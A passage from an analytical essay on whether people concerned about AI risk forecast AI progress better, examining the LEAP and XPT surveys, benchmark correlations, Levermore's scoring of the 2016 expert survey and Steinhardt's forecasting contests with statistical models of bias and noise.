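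Ambiguous wording is harder to detect. Forecasters in the survey had to predict "annualized revenue", the yearly total a company would earn at its current rate. For a fast-growing company, this is far above what it earned over the past year. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly used the annualized figure, two clearly used the full-year total, and the other 22 did not make clear which they used. Epoch AI concluded that confusion over the term probably did not explain the large underestimate, partly because the survey included an annualized figure as the starting point. That figure was also out of date, as it was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and forecasters needed the December number.

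### The dispute over LEAP's progress scenarios

The best-documented argument about wording concerns LEAP's first wave, in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as "best matching" reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as experts seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

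Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate and that 24% of the panel will wrongly choose "rapid". Both answer 24%, although they disagree about the chance of rapid progress. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. For the first panellist, it is the average, 24%, under squared error, but the median, 10%, under absolute error. Few people answering a long survey would have worked this out, and at least one admitted that he had given his own probability instead.

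The institute's researchers asked about votes so that they could score the panel, since votes can be counted but nobody can objectively resolve whether progress was "rapid". Experiments on other subjects have also found that people rewarded for predicting skilled forecasters' answers can be as accurate as people rewarded for predicting events. These reasons justify asking the question, but not reporting the answer as a probability. By December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not affect the institute's other findings, but it could not establish what each panellist had meant.

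Critics also complained that the "slow progress" scenario was not slow. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. Panellists had no slower scenario to choose. The researchers replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points may be true, but two people who chose the same label may then have had very different futures in mind, which is a reason for caution in using the answers to rank individuals.

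In its eighth wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This wording separates a probability from a share of votes and defines the technology in detail. A panellist's answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about how the other panellists will judge it.

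## Telling forecasting skill from a habit of expecting fast progress

Some people expect AI to advance faster than their peers do on almost every question, and others expect it to advance more slowly. This tendency, or lean, can give a forecaster a good or bad record even if they know nothing about particular benchmarks, because AI sometimes advances faster or slower than expected in many areas at once. If people who worry about AI risk also lean towards fast progress, they will look like better forecasters when AI advances faster than expected and worse ones when it advances more slowly.

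Concern about AI risk and a habit of expecting fast progress can have a common source. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list unpredictability among the things that make AI more dangerous, arguing that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect" and that safety measures then lag behind. Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason both to worry and to forecast high benchmark scores.

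### A model of lean and surprise

Let b be a forecaster's lean, or how far their forecasts lie above the average forecast. Let u be the shared surprise, or how far the results as a whole come in above that average. If nothing else causes errors, the squared error on every question is

(b − u)².

Suppose that worried forecasters' predictions of benchmark scores lean five percentage points towards fast progress, and unworried forecasters' predictions lean five points towards slow progress.

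| | Worried (b = +0.5) | Unworried (b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Results beat the average forecast by 10 points (u = +1) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Results match the average forecast (u = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Results fall 10 points short (u = −1) | 2.25 | 0.25 |

No one in this example knows more than anyone else, but a surprise of ten points in either direction makes one group's error nine times the other's. The gap between the two errors is twice the surprise, or 2u, so it grows with the surprise, and the group with the larger error switches when the surprise goes the other way.

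The model represents skill with a second kind of error, which is specific to each question and smaller for better forecasters. If these errors add 1 to the worried group's average squared error and 0.5 to the unworried group's, the unworried forecasters are more skilled. But when u is +1, their average squared error is 2.75, compared with 1.25 for the worried group.

A stronger lean can make forecasts less accurate, even in a year of fast progress. With u at +1, any lean between 0 and +2 beats the average forecaster, but a lean of +3 gives an error of 4, which is worse than the unworried group's. When u is 0, forecasters with the strongest leans in either direction do worst. If leans are also spread evenly around the average, the correlation between lean and accuracy is zero, even though lean explains every difference in the scores.

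The distortion also depends on how strongly concern correlates with the habit of expecting fast progress. If concern is related to accuracy only through that habit, the correlation between concern and accuracy is roughly the correlation between concern and the habit multiplied by the correlation between the habit and accuracy. If those were 0.3 and 0.6, concern and accuracy would have a misleading correlation of about 0.18.

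Evidence on the first of these links is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in the 2025 AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents. The two groups were about equally accurate, and chance could explain the slight advantage of those with longer timelines. The model predicts such a tie when the shared surprise is small, which was only loosely true in 2025. The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only barely on two of them, and too high on the fifth.

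That comparison was about timelines, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests a weaker link for concern itself. In 2023, the institute brought together 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants to examine their disagreement for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

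The institute concluded that different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. If worried and unworried people have similar expectations for the next few years, a habit of expecting fast progress can't account for much of the difference in their accuracy scores. However, the study had only 22 participants. It also measured how much learning the answer to a forecasting question would change their views on catastrophe, and two people can disagree widely about a benchmark without thinking it matters for extinction.

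### How many tests a set of questions contains

Asking more questions would solve the problem if each one brought a fresh surprise. But if AI as a whole moves faster than expected, the errors on many questions will point the same way. Suppose that n errors each have variance σ² and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas for independent errors it would be σ²/n. The n questions therefore carry as much information about the average error as

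n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Ten questions whose errors correlate at 0.5 carry the information of about 1.8. Adding ninety more raises the figure only to 1.98, and no number of questions can bring it above 2, because the limit is 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten questions are worth 5.3 and a hundred are worth 9.2.

Benchmark scores suggest that the correlation may be substantial. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models rank similarly even on tests of quite different skills. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single statistical factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*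 reached a similar conclusion from 39 benchmarks.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that have few results spread over a long period.

More importantly, these correlations are between AI models' scores, while the formula requires correlations between forecasting errors. If everybody foresaw the general rise in ability, the remaining errors could be unrelated even though the scores rose together. But if one underlying ability drives most scores, an unexpected jump in it will push many results above the forecasts at once. The institute's adversarial collaboration acknowledged that its questions were presumably related and that it did not know how strongly.

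The shared surprise also differs by type of question and period. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an Open Philanthropy analysis, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power. It also describes two earlier sets of forecasts. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. In the other set, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts made predictions in late 2019 and early 2020 on 34 questions that later resolved. Their combined predictions showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. This is slight evidence against assuming that safety experts always expect progress to be faster than it is, though the set mixed them with other forecasters and was too small to separate benchmarks from other questions.

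Pooling questions on different subjects can entirely hide a habit of expecting fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that XPT participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress in climate technology. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have gained accuracy on the AI questions and lost it on the climate questions.

Spreading questions over time helps more than adding more of them, because questions that resolve in the same period are affected by the same surprise. If errors within a year have a correlation of 0.5, ten questions in one year provide as much information as 1.8 independent questions. Two questions in each of five years provide as much as 6.7, provided that surprises are independent from year to year.

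### Noise and sample size

Luck in forecasters' scores weakens any measured correlation with concern, and noise in the measure of concern weakens it further. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. The correlation that researchers should expect to see is

true correlation × √(reliability of concern × reliability of accuracy).

Suppose the measure of concern has a reliability of 0.8. The measure of accuracy is likely to be less reliable when a tournament has only a few dozen resolved questions, so suppose its reliability is 0.4. A true correlation of 0.3 would then be observed as 0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.17.

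The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of people. When the observed correlation is near zero, its 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. The XPT had 169 participants, which gives a margin of about ±0.15. If analysts drop people who skipped too many questions, a realistic sample is 80, which gives a margin of about ±0.22.

These margins apply to the observed correlation, which measurement error shrinks. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of about 0.27, and 0.22 to about 0.39. A null result such as the XPT's therefore rules out a strong relationship between concern and accuracy, but not a modest one in either direction.

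If noise reduced a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.17, a study of 169 people would have about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant result, and a study of 80 people would have about a one-in-three chance. Reaching the conventional target of an 80% chance would take about 270 people.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the shared surprise, however, because every participant faces the same outcomes. The margin of error accounts for the chance that a different set of people would have answered differently, but not for the chance that AI progress could have gone differently. A tournament with 10,000 forecasters could produce a precise and highly significant correlation between concern and accuracy that would have had the opposite sign if one or two discoveries had come a year later.

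### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey

The average squared error of a set of numerical forecasts is exactly the sum of the square of the average error, which shows how badly the forecaster misjudged the overall pace, and the variance of the errors around that average. Suppose three benchmarks end the year at 50%, 60% and 80%. A forecaster who predicted 35%, 45% and 65% was 15 points too low each time and has an average squared error of 225. Another forecaster, who predicted 60%, 50% and 80%, has an average squared error of about 67. The second forecaster scores far better and was right about the overall pace, but only the first correctly predicted the differences between the benchmarks.

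Levermore (2023) made a similar separation for yes-or-no outcomes, using AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and beating the best human players at Angry Birds. For each task, researchers estimated the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

Levermore calculated the Brier score of the median answers as of February 2023 and then scored altered copies of them. Multiplying all the waiting times by the same factor makes the predicted progress faster or slower overall without reordering the tasks, while shuffling the forecasts among the tasks only scrambles their order. AI Impacts published two versions of the analysis, and the second, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives somewhat different scores.

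| Forecasts scored (lower is better) | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All waiting times 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| All waiting times 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Researchers' actual forecasts | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| All waiting times 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| All waiting times 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Forecasts shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

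The actual forecasts score best in both versions. Levermore concluded that the researchers had been about right on the overall pace and had some idea of which areas would advance first. Both conclusions depend on several judgement calls.

The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could accomplish it within a year, whether or not any chose to try. Outsiders cannot observe that, so Levermore counted only tasks that AI systems had publicly accomplished. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he used the researchers' forecasts for 5.5 years ahead to allow a year for building the system. He judged that AI had accomplished 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and that the researchers had expected about 9.

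Graders reasonably disagreed about individual tasks. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey and counted a good high-school history essay as accomplished in 2023, but Levermore did not. Changing that one answer would raise the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, the same increase that came from dividing all their forecast times by 1.2 in the first version.

Levermore also rounded the forecasts. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated the chance at 5.5 years as 10%, although it should be between the two. Rounding down made the researchers look more cautious than they were, which he acknowledged was unfair to them.

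Rounding affects the altered copies even more. Four of the tasks that AI accomplished had a 10% forecast at exactly five years. Multiplying the waiting times by 1.2 moves that date to six years, past the cutoff. The published scores for the longer waiting times match the table of forecasts only if such tasks are then given a zero chance. Levermore's notes describe a different rule, under which no forecast falls below 10%. That rule would give the two slower copies scores of 0.23 and 0.24 and roughly halve the penalty for expecting slower progress.

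The shuffled score is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a single random draw. Across all possible shuffles of the forecasts in the first version, the average score is about 0.27, and roughly one in twenty scores at least as well as the researchers did. This is moderate evidence that they knew something about the order. A forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but choosing that number would have required knowing the final count in advance.

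### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. Alexander had found the 2016 researchers' predictions well balanced, with six tasks accomplished earlier than their median date and six later or overdue. In the 2022 survey, he found nine tasks accomplished earlier than predicted and none later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being accomplished so early.

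AI had already accomplished several of these tasks before the survey. An AI system had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, accomplished five more of the tasks, according to Alexander's judges. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, and that assumption can't explain the error. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to accomplish the tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

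Alexander's suggested explanation is that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked. In both surveys, they put moderately difficult tasks about five to ten years away. Someone with this habit would have seemed accurate in 2016, when several such tasks were about six years away, and very inaccurate in 2022, when they were months away or already done. The median task's predicted date moved three years later between the surveys, about half the six-year shift this habit would produce.

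The reversal weakens the favourable result for 2016. Levermore's test shows that researchers' lean suited one period, but respondents with much the same lean did badly six years later. A worried forecaster who scored well over a single period could have been lucky in the same way.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. For 2022, they predicted 12.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecast for a video-recognition benchmark was also slightly too low. Progress was slower than they expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests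 whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. They predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

The MATH result also shows how much a shared surprise can depend on timing. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the question resolved. If it had appeared a day later, the forecasters' prediction of 12.7% would have been too high.

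*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several sets of predictions from the second round, which covered June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, after the first round's surprising results. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU.

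Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters but below himself and Metaculus. The ranking was provisional because XPT participants had predicted scores for 2024, so he had to judge them by newer Metaculus forecasts. He also noted that the experts may simply have known about Minerva when they answered. A year earlier, informal conversations had given him the impression that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggested that experts did better in the XPT because they made formal predictions with a small reward for being right, and because experts willing to register forecasts may be better forecasters than the rest.

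He then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, which helps distinguish forecasting skill from a habit of expecting fast progress. In 2022 he had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated the gain from each, such as up to 10 percentage points from better prompts that make a model reason step by step. He had found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18.

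Steinhardt estimated that the largest contribution, about 8 points, came from training a model on its own step-by-step solutions. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to improve, but mostly through better prompts, and he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data. He called his reasoning "good but not great". Someone who simply tended to expect fast progress could have predicted the same score, but would have had no reason to list the same causes. The method is limited because Steinhardt graded himself and had only two forecasts to grade.

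### When a lean is knowledge

Worried forecasters can reasonably object to subtracting their lean towards fast progress before judging their accuracy. The overall pace of AI is itself a fact to be predicted, and it may matter more for risk than whether a coding benchmark rises faster than a mathematics benchmark. If these forecasters expected rapid progress because they understood what larger models and more data would do, and were right year after year, the subtraction would remove the effect of that understanding from their scores. On this view, the 2021–2023 record of underestimates is evidence that people who leaned towards fast progress understood AI better.

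The strength of that evidence depends on the number of separate periods. Suppose one observer thinks a lean towards expecting fast progress is in the right direction half the time, and another thinks it is 80% of the time. Each period in which AI beats expectations multiplies the odds that the second observer is right by 1.6, so three such periods multiply them by about four. A single disappointing period multiplies them by 0.4, undoing most of that gain.

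Separate periods are hard to count. In the 2022 survey, the first round of Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, forecasters underestimated the same wave of progress in language models. Treating these results as three independent confirmations would be the same mistake as counting ten related benchmarks as ten tests.

A lean based on understanding should also change when conditions do. In the model, a forecaster who always leans by b beats the average forecaster only if the average surprise is more than half of b. Suppose the surprises over four years are +1, +1, 0 and −1. Someone who leans +0.5 every year has an average squared error of 0.75, the same as the average forecaster. Someone who leans +0.5 in the first two years, 0 in the third and −0.5 in the fourth does equally well as the constant leaner over the first two years, but has an average squared error of 0.19 over all four.

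Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether a forecaster is skilled or habitually expects fast progress. Sarma and colleagues note that LEAP's design may help researchers distinguish real changes of view from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence. Even if expecting faster progress than others do has produced accurate forecasts so far, it may stop doing so as other forecasters learn from their mistakes. Once the average forecast matches the actual pace of AI progress, the people who were right earlier will overestimate progress if their forecasts stay above the average by the same margin.

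## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk and its results

The most direct evidence on whether worried people forecast better comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 and answered questions that would resolve within about three years, so the organisers could compare each person's worry with their accuracy.

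### How the tournament worked

In spring 2022, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, and his research team advertised for participants in a new tournament. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common. They proposed to team superforecasters with subject-matter experts and to cover AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. Volunteers first answered some questions about their views on existential risk.

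The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, going by the list of experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's full 2023 report. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals the other way round, as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. That can't be right, because her own table has 88 superforecasters estimating the risk from AI.

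According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again. The same paper counts 59 questions while the institute counts 172, probably because many questions asked about several dates. Most participants concentrated on a fraction of the questions. In an account quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalled that the organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions.

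The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could not sensibly reward accuracy about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will answer. This gave participants no direct financial reason to misstate their own estimates of the risk.

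### How worried the participants were

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world population falling below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median estimates for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
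| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about six times as high as the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high. The superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

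In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about whether it would arrive. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and the median AI expert gave it 20%. Asked to assume that it would arrive by then, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and AI experts put it at 6%.

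Months of discussion did little to change these views. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they mostly kept their original estimates.

### The first 38 results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

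Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median is at the 57th percentile. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

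Despite that advantage over the public, individual participants failed to beat either of two baselines, one assuming no change and the other extending the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who expect little to change do well on such questions, while worried people may be at a disadvantage. A 10% forecast of a disaster scores worse than a 2% one whenever the disaster doesn't happen, even if 10% was the better estimate.

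Under the log score, the loss on each such question is small, at 0.09, but standardising scores within each question can magnify it. If most of the questions are about disasters that didn't happen, worried people could then look like slightly worse forecasters when they had only been unlucky or had no chance to be right.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster to around the 84th percentile. A median cancels out individual errors in opposite directions but not errors that most people share. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

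### The AI questions

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions and the resulting log score. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Log score, superforecasters | Log score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
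| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' log score was better than the superforecasters' by ln(8.6/2.3), or 1.32. An observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible should have favoured the experts' by 3.7 to 1 after seeing the result. The difference looks minor under the Brier score, at 0.84 for experts and 0.95 for superforecasters, because both groups thought the result very unlikely.

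Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes independent errors. All four results came from the same advance in language models, so the errors were largely shared. The questions also differed in how they could resolve. The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could be settled by 2025 only if AI succeeded early. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open, and forecasters who expected a later date would not yet have received credit. An early round of scoring that includes questions of this type therefore favours people who expected fast progress.

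The experts' figures may also come from a small sample. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered some of the XPT's questions on long-term AI progress, and nine gave a date for advanced AI. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually well-informed people could have moved the experts' average considerably.

One other forecast fits the same pattern. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that superforecasters' median estimate for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million by mid-2023.

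The experts' advantage seems to conflict with a finding in the institute's 2023 report, quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, that there was "little or no separation between the groups" on benchmark scores for 2030. One possible explanation is that the groups had similar central forecasts but different degrees of confidence. Suppose two people both expect a score of 50%, one with a standard deviation of 10 points and the other with 16. The first gives a 7% chance to a score of 65% or more, and the second gives it 17%. If AI then reaches 65%, the less confident person gets a much better accuracy score, even though both had the same central forecast. The experts may therefore have gained by allowing for surprises, which is a different skill from predicting how fast AI would improve.

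### The test of concern against accuracy

The institute also tested whether individual participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the text of its summary, the institute gives no exact coefficients and mentions no separate test using only the AI questions. Without that test, the XPT results cannot show whether people who were more worried about AI also made better forecasts about AI.

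In a second comparison, the institute divided participants into quartiles by accuracy and calculated each quartile's median estimate of each risk by 2100, with a margin of error obtained by repeatedly resampling the participants. The median should have risen with accuracy if worried people were better forecasters, and fallen if they were worse. The institute found that accuracy "did not consistently align with any particular position on long-term risks".

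The quartile comparison is useful because risk estimates vary widely. The difference between 0.1% and 3% has little effect on an ordinary correlation compared with the difference between 3% and 40%, although the first is a thirtyfold disagreement. A few very worried people can therefore determine the coefficient. Medians are much less sensitive to extreme answers. But each quartile contains only about 42 people, and sorting people into four groups discards information about how much their accuracy differed.

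The tests that found the same null result for several risks were not independent. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggested that this pattern might come from beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, a correlation between accuracy and AI concern would partly measure whether people who are pessimistic in general forecast well.

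Another limitation of the test was already visible in the 2023 report, two years before the scoring. The report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. People who give similar forecasts receive similar scores, whatever happens. The lack of a correlation therefore doesn't show whether worried people's distinctive beliefs about later decades are right, because those beliefs had little effect on the forecasts that the institute could score.

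*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern, in which participants with strong concerns about AI gave unusually extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. The paper suggests that people may search for evidence that confirms their views, especially when embarrassing feedback is less likely. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if worried participants believed that the danger comes from systems more powerful than any they expected by 2024, since they would then have no reason to make unusual short-range forecasts.

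### Why groups and individuals gave different results

The AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and gave higher probabilities to the AI advances that later occurred. Among individual forecasters, however, concern had no clear relationship with accuracy. Both results can be true, partly because the accuracy scores covered several subjects, not only AI.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. When the institute combined the subjects, larger errors like these could offset the experts' advantage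 on AI.

The AI experts who were too cautious about AI and the climate experts who were too hopeful about hydrogen were presumably different people, because the 2023 report separates experts in a question's own field ("domain experts") from other experts. Their opposite results can cancel out in a comparison of groups, but that comparison doesn't show how well a particular AI expert forecasts energy prices. The individual test, by contrast, depends on the mix of questions each person answered. If an AI expert also answered many questions on energy and weapons, their score would mostly measure something other than knowledge of AI.

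Even a visible difference between groups can produce a very small correlation between individuals. Suppose half the participants are experts, and that they exceed the superforecasters by half a standard deviation in both concern and accuracy on AI. Suppose also that concern and accuracy are unrelated within each group. The correlation across all participants is then

(0.5 × 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.06.

If the accuracy score weights AI equally with three other subjects whose results are unrelated to concern or to accuracy on AI, the correlation is halved again, to about 0.03. A tournament with 169 participants has almost no chance of detecting a correlation of either size. The correlation would disappear if the more worried members of each group tended to forecast slightly worse than their colleagues.

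The comparison between groups is also weak evidence about whether worry and accuracy affect each other. The groups differed in their knowledge of AI, their forecasting experience and how they came to join the tournament. An AI expert might have assigned high probabilities to good benchmark scores after reading the latest papers, and might have joined because of a longstanding fear of AI. Worry and accuracy would then be correlated across the two groups even though neither affected the other.

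To separate these explanations, the institute would need to score only AI questions and test whether the more worried superforecasters outperformed other superforecasters, then do the same for AI experts. The test among experts would have little statistical power if only a handful answered each question, so the superforecasters are the more promising group.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

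Participants who were better at predicting others' answers, a skill the organisers call "intersubjective accuracy", gave lower probabilities to catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar compared the most accurate fifth of each group on this measure with the whole group.

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Best fifth of superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (29–30) | Best fifth of AI experts (5) |
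|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction at less than a tenth of the expert median, though there were only five of them. The superforecasters who were best at this put the risk about three quarters below the superforecaster median.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who understand how well-informed people reason also tend to judge the world well. Hadshar says that the measure has predicted short-range accuracy in earlier research, but that nobody knows whether it does so over decades. If it does, the result is a reason to give more weight to low estimates of AI risk.

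But the measure can penalise someone for being right when most others are wrong. Suppose the typical participant puts a risk at 0.4%. One person believes it is 20% and guesses others will say 5%. Another believes it is 0.3% and guesses others will say 0.5%. The second person gets the better reciprocal score, even if the true risk is 20%. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts. Assuming that others share one's views is a real error of judgment, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

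Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well, but superforecasters came out ahead because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters form a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Part of their success may come from knowing their friends' habits.

The 2025 results add little support for using skill at predicting others' forecasts as a proxy for accuracy. If that skill went with both actual short-run accuracy and low risk estimates, accurate short-run forecasters might also give low risk estimates. The institute found no such relationship. The proxy could still be valid, because the implied relationship could be weak. If the skill had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy with risk estimates,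 the expected correlation between accuracy and risk estimates would be only −0.09.

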